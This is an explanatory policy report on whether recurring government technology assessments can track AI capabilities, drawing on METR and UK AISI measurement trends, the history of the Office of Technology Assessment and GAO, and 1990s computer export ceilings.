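# Can government-mandated recurring technology assessments track fast-moving AI capabilities?

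## What are recurring technology assessments, and what does tracking AI require?

A recurring technology assessment is a study, or a series of tests, that a law or a body with comparable authority requires someone to repeat or keep up to date. This requirement, the mandate, specifies who must report, on what, to whom and how often. Legislatures issue such mandates because few of their members know in detail the technologies they vote on, and most of the experts work for the executive branch or for the companies selling the products. AI is hard to assess this way because a study may describe models that their makers have already replaced by the time it is published.

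These assessments take three forms, which differ mainly in where the evidence comes from. In an expert study, staff gather documents, consult specialists and write a long analysis of a technology and its likely effects. The standard examples come from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which produced about 750 assessments and papers for the US Congress between 1972 and 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. In an intelligence-style threat report, analysts use secret and open sources to judge what adversaries can do and may do next, as in the Annual Threat Assessment that the US Director of National Intelligence must give Congress every year. In a repeated measurement, an agency runs the same test, or a comparable one, on successive generations of a product and publishes the scores. The National Institute of Standards and Technology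 (NIST), the US federal measurement agency, does this with face recognition software, and its AI centre, CAISI (officially CAISSI since autumn 2026), now tests AI models.

Each form has a weakness that comes from the evidence it uses. Experts can take on questions that no test covers, but they need time. Readers of a threat report usually cannot check its sources. Test scores are easy to compare, but only on what the test covers. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, argued that governments rely too much on convening experts case by case, which is slow, and should measure AI routinely instead. They distinguished measurement, which reduces uncertainty about a question, from monitoring, which repeats the measurement to show changes. They still saw a role for expert panels, but argued that without a steady stream of data, officials often cannot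 tell when a panel is worth convening.

### What it means to track a technology

People use "tracking" to mean at least three tasks. A nowcast is an estimate of what AI systems can do now. A forecast is a dated statement, ideally with a probability, about what they will be able to do. A warning is a notice that a model is close to a policy-relevant threshold or has crossed it.

Forecasts of AI capabilities can quickly become outdated, as one by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at the AI testing non-profit METR, shows. In January 2026, the best model METR had measured could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a human engineer around five hours. Cotra predicted that this figure would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for a newer model. In *I underestimated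 AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative, with ten months of the year still left.

A warning also needs a threshold chosen beforehand. In the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest tying reassessment to events that outsiders can observe, such as an AI system completing a multiweek software project on its own or AI automating more than half of AI research. Such a trigger is useful only if the nowcast is recent, since an agency that learns a year late that the threshold was crossed can't give a timely warning.

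Any of these products can be judged on accuracy, timeliness and influence. An assessment is accurate if the systems could do what the assessors said they could or, for forecasts, if the stated probabilities match how often the events occur (calibration). It is timely if the evidence is still current and the decision still open when the report arrives. It is influential if someone with power changes a law, a budget or a plan because of it.

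An assessment's influence may not reflect its accuracy, because readers usually have to act before they can check it. In the meantime, they are persuaded by its authority, its balance and how well it fits the decision they face. Sarma and colleagues argue that decision-makers have underused forecasts partly because knowing that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening doesn't help them much in judging whether a given action would change that chance. Even a well-calibrated forecast can therefore go unused. METR's chart of AI progress, by contrast, became perhaps the best-known graph in the field, but MIT Technology Review found that people often misread it, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Accuracy can be hard to judge even afterwards, because if lawmakers act on a warning and the harm never occurs,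 nobody can easily tell whether they prevented it or the warning was a false alarm.

### How researchers measure AI capability

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download and run, and such models usually trail the frontier by some months. This capability lag is the time between the first model reaching some measured ability and a later model matching it.

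Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that they can score. Developers may train a model, by accident or otherwise, on material that contains the tasks, which inflates its score. The usual defence is a held-out benchmark, whose owners keep the tasks private. Even a private benchmark becomes saturated when the best models score too high for the results to distinguish them. Sarma and colleagues found that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, so a statute that named a particular benchmark would probably still be in force after that benchmark had stopped being useful.

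To follow change over years, researchers need a scale that stays meaningful as models improve. METR's answer is the time horizon. Its staff first establish how long skilled people take over each task, by paying them to attempt it where they can and by using expert estimates where they cannot. They then have the model attempt each task six times and fit a logistic curve to the results. If *t* is the time a person needs, the curve gives the probability of success as

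p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b·ln t)))

where *a* reflects the model's general ability and *b* how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the value of *t* at which p = 0.5, which works out as e^(a/b). The 80% horizon is e^((a − ln 4)/b), which is always shorter.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours, not to how long the model works. The person is assumed to be a newcomer without context, such as a freelancer, rather than an employee who knows the codebase. On tasks it completes, the model is typically several times faster than a person. Its chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, an OpenAI model, has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours,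 GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, estimates the doubling time of AI cyberattack skills, meaning how long measured skills such as finding and exploiting software weaknesses take to double. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives an estimate, as of February 2026, of 4.7 months since late 2024, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. UK AISI's estimate three months earlier was 8 months. Two models tested afterwards, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, performed well above both trends, so the doubling time may already be shorter than 4.7 months.

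### The age of information

Once capability has a doubling time, the cost of a late report becomes something one can calculate. Call the time between the last evidence a report used and the moment someone relies on it the age of information. It depends on two quantities:

- P, the production time, runs from the last evidence to publication and covers analysis, review and clearance.
- R, the reporting interval, runs from one edition to the next.

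An edition's evidence is P months old on publication day and P + R months old when the next edition appears R months later. Someone who opens the newest edition on a random day therefore relies on evidence that is P + R/2 months old on average. If capability doubles every D months, it has grown by a factor of 2^(A/D) by the time the evidence is A months old.

Take an annual report that needs six months to produce, and a doubling time of five months (P = 6, R = 12, D = 5). The average age is 6 + 12/2 = 12 months, and 2^(12/5) is about 5.3. So on a typical day the best systems score about 5.3 times higher on the measured scale than those in the report. Just before the next edition the age is 18 months and the factor is 2^(18/5), or about 12. Even on the morning of publication it is 2.3. (These figures slightly flatter the report. Growth is exponential, so the late months weigh more, and the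 factor averaged over the whole cycle is about 5.9.)

A monthly bulletin that takes one month to produce (P = 1, R = 1) has an average age of 1.5 months and a factor of about 1.2.

Publishing more often is not enough to keep assessments current. If the agency publishes monthly but still takes six months to produce each report, the average age is 6.5 months and the factor is about 2.5. If it keeps the annual cycle but cuts production to one month, the average age is 7 months and the factor is about 2.6. Cutting production time (P) by a month lowers the average age by a full month, while cutting the interval between reports (R) by a month lowers it by only half a month. A mandate that sets only how often an agency reports does not limit P. There is also a minimum to P, because one METR evaluation takes at least one to two weeks of calendar time. METR skips some releases for lack of capacity.

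Government agencies have reached much the same view. In June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated "in months, not years", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). In December Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is now likely out of date, according to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*. The annual report in the example would on average miss that standard, since a reader in December 2026 would typically be relying on evidence from December 2025.

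### Where the model breaks down

The formula is only as good as D, and D is an estimate. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 and recalculated its trend. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mostly because the new tasks pushed estimates for older models down and for recent ones up. The choice of period matters even more. Here is the same annual report (P = 6, R = 12) and the same monthly bulletin under five published doubling times:

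| Doubling time | Source and tasks | Annual report, average | Annual report, worst case | Monthly bulletin, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | AISI, cyber, November 2025 estimate | 2.8 times | 4.8 times | 1.1 times |
| 196 days | METR, software, since 2019 | 3.6 times | 6.9 times | 1.2 times |
| 4.7 months | AISI, cyber, February 2026 estimate | 5.9 times | 14 times | 1.2 times |
| 131 days | METR, software, since 2023 | 6.9 times | 18 times | 1.3 times |
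| 89 days | METR, software, since 2024 | 17 times | 71 times | 1.4 times |

The annual report's error is large in every row, but nobody could have predicted how large. The bulletin's error barely changes from row to row. This difference is probably the best argument for frequent reporting, because it holds even for someone who distrusts all five estimates.

Errors in human completion times affect METR's estimated trend less than its estimates for individual models. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for such errors, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The time horizons of individual models were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the normal spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This makes nowcasting harder, because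 a nowcast estimates the current level of capability.

Capability levels are also hardest to measure at the top. UK AISI's cyber suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. METR treats any time horizon above 16 hours as unreliable when measured with the task set it was using in May 2026. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used longer and more open-ended tasks and reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

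A twelvefold increase in time horizon is not a twelvefold increase in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refits METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. It finds that difficulty for AI hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The factor 2^(A/D) measures growth on the chosen scale, so the same factor can represent a small or a large gain in ability.

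Finally, benchmarks measure only part of a capability. They favour work that a computer can check, and models are weaker where success takes judgement. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures from inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than the one OpenAI reported for its own work and 41 times longer than Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon was also growing more slowly than the extrapolations implied. If that holds generally, an annual report on AI in ordinary research work would become outdated more slowly than the table suggests.

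For cyberattacks, assessments may instead underestimate what AI can do. UK AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) so that it can compare models over time, and its researchers acknowledge that this understates the models' abilities. Their early network tests also used small, undefended systems, so it was unclear how the skills would transfer to defended ones. fromIT reports that by December 2026 an AI model had broken into a hardened British test network on every run.

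## How accurate, timely and influential was the Office of Technology Assessment?

OTA operated for more than two decades, long enough for its record to show how well expert studies serve a legislature. Congress created it in October 1972, when the executive branch proposed most new technology programmes and supplied most of the expert testimony about them. According to the Congressional Research Service, Representative Chuck Mosher complained in that year's debate that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the agencies' experts. OTA's basic task was to give Congress early indications of the likely benefits and harms of technologies.

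### How the office made a study

A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, governed OTA. A committee chair could request a study independently or on behalf of the senior minority member or a majority of the committee. The board and OTA's director could also start one, but an ordinary member of Congress could not. The board approved every assessment, according to the briefing paper in the House Committee on Science's *Scientific and Technical Advice for the U.S. Congress* (2006), the record of a hearing on what should replace the office.

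The 1972 act gave OTA a permanent duty to assess technology, but it set no timetable and did not require the office to return to a subject, so its work on a topic stayed up to date only if a committee chair kept asking about it. Russell Peterson, the second director, tried to change this by drawing up a list of priority topics to study before committees asked for them. The committee chairs on OTA's board saw the list as competition for their own requests, and the effort failed. Peter Blair, a former assistant director of OTA, describes this in Statecraft's interview *How to Assess the Future's Technologies*.

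*Policy Analysis at OTA* (1993), an internal review by five staff members, is the most detailed account of the methods of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). For each study, a team of two to six people convened an advisory panel, hired contractors, held workshops and sent drafts through several rounds of outside review. The 18 reports in the review averaged 254 pages, and 11 of them cost between $300,000 and $600,000. Contractors did most of the work on several early studies, but their reports were too technical for congressional staff, so OTA's own analysts took over the writing. Congress limited OTA to 143 staff from fiscal year 1985 onwards. Its annual budget grew from $2 million in fiscal 1974 to $21.3 million in fiscal 1995, about 1 percent of what Congress spent on the legislative branch.

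The act also barred OTA from running laboratories or test facilities. OTA could require federal agencies to hand over data, and its board could issue subpoenas, though it never did. Blair told Statecraft that when an agency was reluctant, OTA called on board members, many of whom chaired the relevant committees, and usually got what it wanted. This worked for government research programmes, which depended on those committees for money. But OTA could not test a technology itself, or retest it a year later, so it had to rely on other people's measurements.

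### How late the reports were

Blair (2021), in *Toward More Effective Science and Technology Advice for Congress*, considers advice credible if it is authoritative, objective and independent, and suited to Congress if it is relevant, useful and timely. OTA's customers rated it highly on authority, objectivity and independence, with some reservations, and complained most about its usefulness and timeliness.

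The evidence comes mainly from OTA's self-study. Its reviewers read 18 reports, two from each of the office's nine programmes, which is about three-quarters of the number OTA published in a typical year. They also paid four former congressional staffers to evaluate 12 reports and interviewed 13 current staffers by telephone. This method probably makes the office look better than it was, because programme managers picked the 18 reports as examples of good policy analysis, and the staffers already knew OTA's work. The study left out members and aides who had never read an OTA report.

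Even so, the reports were slow. The 18 studies took 26 months on average, and the longest took more than 36. Elsewhere the reviewers put the average at about two years, and they warn that OTA's records of start dates were unreliable. A Congress lasts 24 months, so a 26-month study requested on its first day would have arrived after that Congress ended. Staffers said that reports often missed the sessions at which committees amend bills. Some were frustrated that OTA would not do a smaller study with policy options when they needed one quickly.

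OTA was only partly to blame for late assessments. It sometimes promised dates it could not meet, because it lacked staff or had underestimated the work. Committees also asked too late for any full assessment to be ready for the vote.

If a 26-month study of AI stopped gathering evidence at the halfway point, and the capability it measured doubled every five months, that capability would have grown about sixfold by publication.

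Two of the 18 reports were finished much faster. *Exploring the Moon and Mars* took about six months, and *Improving Automobile Fuel Economy* took 15 months with only one person working on it. Congressional and OTA staff considered both reports good. Each had a project director who had already led several assessments and knew something about the subject. The reviewers concluded that OTA did not always need 18 to 24 months and suggested experimenting with shorter assessments.

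However, one outside expert urged OTA's leaders to resist requests for quick analysis, because each one took people away from long-term questions that no other part of the government had time to consider. Interim products also delayed the main report. One team spent as much time analysing bills for committees as on the full assessment.

The reports were also not always easy to use. Most of the current staffers said they usually had time to read only the summary, and the reviewers rated just 10 of the 18 reports as very good or better for readability. The weakest part was usually the policy options, which many staffers wanted most. About eight of the reports listed options with little or no analysis of their costs or effects. Project directors most often told the reviewers that they had developed the options through staff brainstorming or by "sitting and thinking" themselves.

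### Were the reports right?

OTA's self-study did not systematically check the agency's findings against later events, and OTA may never have done so. The study's reviewers judged each report as a stand-alone document. A report could also pass all six of Blair's tests, which concern whether Congress regards advice as authoritative and objective, and still turn out to be wrong. The evidence on accuracy is therefore limited to a handful of cases, and former OTA officials supplied much of the testimony about them.

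The best-known case is missile defence. In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. Ash Carter, then a professor and later Secretary of Defense, wrote a background paper on it for OTA in 1984, and the office published full assessments in 1985 and 1988. Blair told Statecraft that Carter addressed the narrow question of whether the system would work, and that on the evidence of the time it was fairly clear that the system as first conceived would not.

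The Congressional Research Service reports that the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued in 1984 that the paper was politically biased. Heritage noted that experts from the missile defence programme and the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory had questioned its technical accuracy. OTA's director, Jack Gibbons, asked three analysts to review the paper. They praised it and advised him not to withdraw it, but Heritage described them as unsympathetic to missile defence.

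No administration built such a shield in the following three decades, which supports OTA's assessment, though less strongly than it seems to. The Soviet Union's collapse in 1991 removed the main reason to pay for the system, so nobody learned whether a fully funded one would have failed.

A second case is OTA's 1980s study of whether the power system would keep working if the government let more companies compete to supply electricity. Blair says OTA found that competition was technically feasible if introduced carefully, and that this is what happened. He ran OTA's energy programme, so he is judging his own side's work. The grid did keep working in most places as competition grew, but California suffered rolling blackouts in 2000 and 2001 after it adopted badly designed market rules. OTA's finding is compatible with both outcomes, because anyone can blame a failure on careless reform. Conditional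 findings like this are useful to legislators, who can influence the conditions, but nobody can score them like a dated forecast with a probability.

The self-study measures objectivity, which is the closest it comes to measuring accuracy. The reviewers found problematic lapses in six or seven of the 18 reports (their chapters give different numbers). Most were minor, such as a controversial premise left undefended, but one report was so one-sided that it invited a charge of outright advocacy. The reviewers heard no complaint that OTA consistently favoured one party. However, an outside expert complained that its options leaned towards federal action, and few of the 18 reports offered any option for reducing federal action.

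These counts may be unreliable. The OTA reviewers and the former congressional staffers read ten of the same reports. Each group found lapses of objectivity in five, but they agreed on only four of the ten, two with lapses and two without. If each group had picked five reports at random, they would have agreed on five on average. Ten reports is a tiny sample, but the result suggests that experienced readers had no common idea of what a biased report looked like. The reviewers themselves concluded that people meant different things by the word.

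### Which reports changed anything?

Blair's clearest example of OTA's influence is its work on air pollution. In the late 1980s, while Congress was debating changes to the Clean Air Act, OTA published an assessment of the trade-offs. The committees in charge of the bill then repeatedly consulted the analysts who had written the assessment. Both parties asked them to model how particular provisions would affect particular states, and Senator Ted Stevens called them shared staff. Congress passed major amendments to the act in 1990.

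Blair's account does not show that the law would have been different without OTA, but it does show how OTA influenced the committees. The published report established that the analysts knew the subject and were fair, and the committees then relied on the analysts more than the report. An agency that publishes a report and moves its staff to the next topic would lose most of this influence.

OTA's self-study cites several laws that clearly drew on reports the office had published up to five years earlier. This lasting influence counts in OTA's favour on subjects such as hazardous waste or grain quality, where a five-year-old analysis may still be largely correct. It is much less reassuring for AI, because a 2026 law based on a 2021 account of AI capabilities would be written for systems that predate ChatGPT.

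The missile defence studies had the opposite outcome. The Reagan administration and congressional Republicans received them very badly, and the programme continued. Senator Jesse Helms told colleagues in 1988 that OTA's work on the subject was "both pernicious and distorted". The studies were relevant and came out while Congress was still debating the programme, so slowness does not explain why opponents dismissed them.

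Sherwood Boehlert, the Republican chairman of the House Committee on Science, had voted to keep OTA, but he thought its admirers exaggerated what it could do. At the 2006 hearing, he said much of their grief was about the decisions Congress made after getting good advice. His example was a recent report on global temperatures over the past thousand years by the National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory body. Some members of Congress accepted it, while others looked for individual papers that would let them avoid its conclusions.

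### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won control of both houses in the 1994 elections and promised to shrink government, starting with Congress. In 1995 they ended OTA's funding. Critics made three main charges against OTA, and each had a serious reply.

The critics' first complaint was bias. Donald Lambro, a Washington Times reporter, wrote in 1980 that many OTA studies reflected the views of Senator Ted Kennedy, a leading Democrat. Defenders pointed to the evenly divided board and the outside reviewers. Even the Heritage Foundation, in the paper that attacked OTA's missile defence work, called the agency's quality controls as careful as those of its sister agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service. The complaint probably arose as much from OTA's structure as from the content of its studies, because Democrats controlled the House throughout OTA's working life until 1995,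 so the chairs who requested House studies were always Democrats.

Representative Ron Packard, who managed the spending bill, relied most on the argument that OTA duplicated other bodies' work. He praised its service as invaluable but said that the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office, or GAO), the Congressional Research Service and the National Academies could do the same work. OTA's supporters answered that each of those bodies did something else. OTA's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* describes GAO as evaluating existing programmes, the Congressional Research Service as giving quick answers and OTA as providing deeper technical analysis. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, added in 2006 that the National Academies usually recommend a single course of action, whereas many members want to see the options and choose for themselves.

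The record after OTA closed gives some support to its defenders. Congress asked the National Academies for more studies at first, but its requests soon fell back to their earlier level. GAO did not publish a technology assessment until 2002, and it produced only 16 between then and 2019, fewer than OTA published in a typical year. If the other agencies had been doing the same work, they would presumably have done more of it after OTA closed. Another explanation is that most members of Congress did not miss OTA's reports.

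OTA's defenders had the least to say about the charge that it was slow. Robert Walker, a former Republican chairman of the House science committee, wrote in 2001 that OTA's reports too often came well after decisions had been made. Supporters replied that the office also gave briefings, testimony and short memoranda while a study was under way. The self-study examined only the full reports, so it could not settle the question.

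Blair does not think any of these charges alone explains the closure. In the Statecraft interview he gives three reasons, of which one is slowness and the other two are political. OTA had served committee chairs, and about a third of the members of Congress were new, so many neither knew what the office was nor cared. Abolishing it also let the new majority claim to have eliminated an entire agency by cutting about 1 percent of the legislative budget. Two Republicans, Amo Houghton and Henry Hyde, tried to save the work by moving a smaller OTA into the Congressional Research Service at $15 million a year, but failed. Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so it could reopen the office by funding it again.

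OTA's users thought it the best or nearly the best policy organization in its field, but too few of them were in Congress when it needed their votes. Good work alone therefore does not ensure that a government's AI assessor will last.

### What replaced it

GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, took over part of the job. In 2001 Congress gave it up to $500,000 for a trial assessment, due by 15 June 2002. GAO chose to study the use of fingerprints and other biometrics at the border. It applied its normal audit procedures and took advice from 35 outside experts at two meetings convened by the National Academies. The report came out in November 2002, five months late. External reviewers said that GAO had done a very good job in a short time and without previous experience, but that it had few staff with enough scientific and technical breadth to evaluate a range of policy options.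 GAO did three more trial assessments by 2006, on cyber security, wildfires and cargo containers.

In 2019 GAO set up a team called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics, with plans to grow from 49 analysts to 140. Three of its AI reports, published between June 2024 and April 2025, covered generative AI's commercial uses, its training and deployment, and its environmental and human effects. METR's trend for software tasks since 2023 implies that AI capability doubles every 131 days. At that rate, capability would have grown about fivefold between the first report and the third.

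Blair doubts that GAO has replaced what Congress lost. He argues that its assessments lack the features that made OTA's strong, such as peer review and access to expert staff and outside advisers. GAO's 2002 biometrics study did use outside experts, so the criticism does not fit every case. His point about hiring may matter more. OTA's analysts had little job security, so the office could replace them as its subjects changed. GAO's staff have something closer to civil service protection, which makes it harder to bring in new specialists quickly, as an agency following AI would often need to do.

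GAO also brings political risks. In June 2025 House Republicans proposed cutting its budget by about half, from $811.9 million to $415.4 million (Bloomberg Government, *Deep Cuts to GAO Proposed in House Legislative Spending Measure*, 2025). A subcommittee approved the cut by six votes to four. Democrats said the cut reflected White House anger at GAO for investigating whether the administration could withhold money Congress had approved, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Votes to Slash GAO Budget, Democrats Cry Foul*.

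That cut did not become law, but another was proposed within a year. On 30 April 2026 the same subcommittee approved a bill that would cut $200 million from GAO, according to *Weakening GAO Harms Taxpayers and Decreases Accountability* (POGO, 2026), a letter from a watchdog group that opposes the cut. The full House Appropriations Committee then backed a budget of $611.9 million by 34 votes to 28, Roll Call reported. By November GAO's prospects had improved. *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts* (Heller, 2026) reported that a legislative branch spending bill would raise GAO's budget by nearly 6 percent, close to the full amount GAO had requested.

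OTA was easy to abolish because it was small and separate, and few members of Congress would notice its absence. GAO's technology team is harder to abolish, but it could lose a quarter or half of its money because of this dispute over presidential spending powers, which had little to do with technology assessment. The team would also have to compete for its share, since GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) lists science and technology among the areas that the money would support, alongside fraud prevention, national security, cybersecurity and health care costs.

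### Proposals to revive the office

Several current proposals would restore OTA's function. In late October 2026 Representative Mark Takano, a California Democrat, introduced H.R. 10946, which would re-create OTA as the Congressional Office of Technology. His four co-sponsors include one Republican, Jay Obernolte. Will (2026), in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*, reports that the office would have to answer questions within two weeks and coordinate with GAO and the Congressional Research Service to avoid duplicating their work. These provisions respond to two old complaints about OTA, slowness and duplication. But Congress had only about two months left to pass the bill when Takano introduced it, and similar bills have failed.

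The bill also specifies no funding. The most recent request, from 34 House Democrats in May 2025, was for $6 million (Capitol Hill Citizen, 2025). The House approved the same amount in 2019, but the final law left it out. OTA's last full budget was worth $33.4 million in 2019 dollars, so $6 million would give the new office less than a fifth of that.

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology has released two other plans as draft bills. The *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would make GAO's technology team permanent in law, and the commission also wants Congress to fund more scanning of emerging technologies. The *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026) would create an Office of the Congressional Science and Technology Advisor. In July 2026 the commission was still looking for members of Congress to sponsor the Tech FUTURES Act.

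The two-week deadline in Takano's bill would shorten production time, which is the right approach if the goal is current information. Staffing may be the harder problem. Under the bill, scientists and engineers on leave from universities or companies could serve for up to a year. They would bring recent knowledge of the field, which matters for AI. But OTA's two fastest reports came from project directors who had already done several assessments, and an analyst who leaves after a year will not have that experience. A small permanent staff alongside the visitors would help, though $6 million would not pay for many people.

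Faster answers would not be enough if few members of Congress asked questions. *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), by the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group that supports a new office, argues that the office must become the first place members go to find out what issues are coming, so that they bring their questions early. OTA's old rules made this unlikely, since only committee chairs, the board and the director could start a study. Letting every member make requests would give a new office more supporters, but also more requests than a small staff could handle. The office would probably cut the work nobody in Congress had asked for first, such as regular updates on AI capabilities.

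## Have governments kept technology lists and computing thresholds up to date?

No law required OTA to revisit a subject it had already studied, but Congress did require the executive branch to justify each change to the export limits on powerful computers, maintain a list of militarily critical technologies, and report every two years on the technologies that mattered most to the country.

### Export limits on fast computers

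In the 1990s American companies needed a government licence to sell their most powerful computers to countries such as China, Russia and India, because a machine that forecasts the weather can also help to design aircraft or simulate nuclear explosions. Officials judged a computer's power by its rating in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which manufacturers calculated themselves, mostly from the processor's clock speed. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a higher rating in principle meant more raw speed, but it did not show how well a computer would run a particular program.

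The Commerce Department set the limit at 195 MTOPS in 1992 and raised it to 1,500 in 1994, as McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) recount in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*. From January 1996 it sorted countries into four tiers by risk. Buyers in Western Europe and Japan (tier 1) needed no licence, and buyers in countries such as Iran and North Korea (tier 4) could get almost nothing. Most of the argument was about tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Israel. The ceilings above which a sale to those countries needed a licence moved as follows:

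| Announced | Ceiling for civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Ceiling for military buyers (MTOPS) | Months since previous change |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 | |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 | 42 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 | 6 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | 6 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | 5 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | 12 |

President Clinton decided in 1993 that officials should review the limits periodically, according to the Bureau of Export Administration, the Commerce Department office then in charge of them. But the tier 3 ceilings did not change for three and a half years. By October 1999, single processors from Motorola and AMD, rated at 2,469 and 2,130 MTOPS respectively, exceeded the 2,000 MTOPS limit that still applied to military buyers.

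The ceiling for civilian buyers rose 27-fold between January 1996 and January 2002, doubling about every 15 months on average. All of the increase came in the 29 months from July 1999, when the ceiling doubled every six months on average. From the 1992 limit of 195, it had risen nearly a thousandfold by January 2002, doubling about once a year.

Ordinary computers improved more slowly. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) lists a Pentium III processor on sale that October at 1,710 MTOPS, and McLoughlin and Fergusson put most new desktop computers in 2004 at between 6,000 and 12,000. Those figures imply that performance doubled every 20 to 32 months.

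The ceiling rose faster than the performance of desktop computers because officials tied it to servers, and to bigger ones over time. Their July 1999 figure of 12,300 almost exactly matched the rating that Intel expected for an eight-processor server a year later. Their January 2002 figure of 190,000, about 15 times higher, matched a server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. Faster processors account for a factor of 3.9 in that increase, since the rating per processor rose from about 1,530 to about 5,940, and the move from eight processors to 32 accounts for a factor of four. So about half of the doublings came from better chips, and the rest came from a judgement about how large a machine the government could still hope to control.

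That judgement relied on an incorrect forecast. The administration told Congress that ten named companies would make 32-processor Itanium servers widely available by early 2002. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reported, after auditors contacted all ten, that only Unisys was making one. Some of the others planned to follow in 2003 or later, and the rest had no plans to. The forecast was based on information from the computer industry, whose trade coalition had asked for the higher ceiling. Commerce could have run its own study of what foreign suppliers offered, but senior officials told GAO that they lacked the resources.

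An earlier forecast is harder to judge. In 1995 Stanford researchers working for the Commerce and Defense Departments predicted that machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be widely available by 1997. Commerce announced in 1998 that the researchers had been right, but it cited only a prediction that machines above 2,000 MTOPS would be widely available. GAO complained the same year that the Stanford team had offered no empirical evidence that exports of such machines could not be controlled. It also found that tier 3 countries could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers free of export controls. Commerce and GAO could both be right, because American companies dominated the market.

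### The notice Congress required

In the defence authorisation act for 1998, Congress also required exporters to notify Commerce before selling a machine above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. The Departments of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy then had ten days to object and force a licence application. The President could raise this notification level only by sending Congress a written justification and waiting 180 days, which Congress later cut to 60.

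One level applied for only 22 days after the longer wait of 180 days, according to dates in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *White House Announcement of February 3, 2006* (2006). Clinton sent Congress his case for a level of 28,000 MTOPS on 30 August 2000, and it took effect on 26 February 2001. By then he had already asked for 85,000 MTOPS, which replaced it on 20 March. An AI capability that doubles every five months would more than double during a 180-day wait.

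The justification had to cover whether foreign suppliers offered comparable machines, what military uses the machines had, and how those uses would affect American security. GAO reviewed the justifications in 1999, 2000 and 2002 and each time found no real assessment of the effect on security. The August 2000 justification discussed 22 of the 172 military uses that an earlier government-sponsored study had listed for machines up to the new ceiling. Defense officials told GAO they had no resources for a fresh review. In 2002 they said the market and the administration's view of what it could control had determined the figure of 190,000. GAO calculated that machines at or below that speed met 98 percent of the Pentagon's military computing needs.

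Congress had asked how dangerous the faster computers were, but the executive branch mostly reported how easy they were to buy. Manufacturers could supply the sales outlook in a letter. Assessing the danger would have required intelligence on which countries could use the computers and for what purposes, which the government was not collecting systematically, according to the 1998 study.

### What the unit missed

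A rating in MTOPS was easy to update because it was one number that anyone could calculate from a chip's specifications. It worked fairly well while a powerful computer was a single large machine. By 2000, though, engineers were linking ordinary computers that needed no licence into clusters rated at up to 70,000 MTOPS, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000). That was two and a half times the ceiling. A research centre in India, a tier 3 country, had built its own cluster. Analysts at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory warned that ignoring clusters led to "a false sense of security".

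The rating was also a poor guide to the performance of single machines because it left out how fast a processor could fetch data from memory or exchange data with other processors. Experts at a 1997 meeting sponsored by the Pentagon found that actual performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two.

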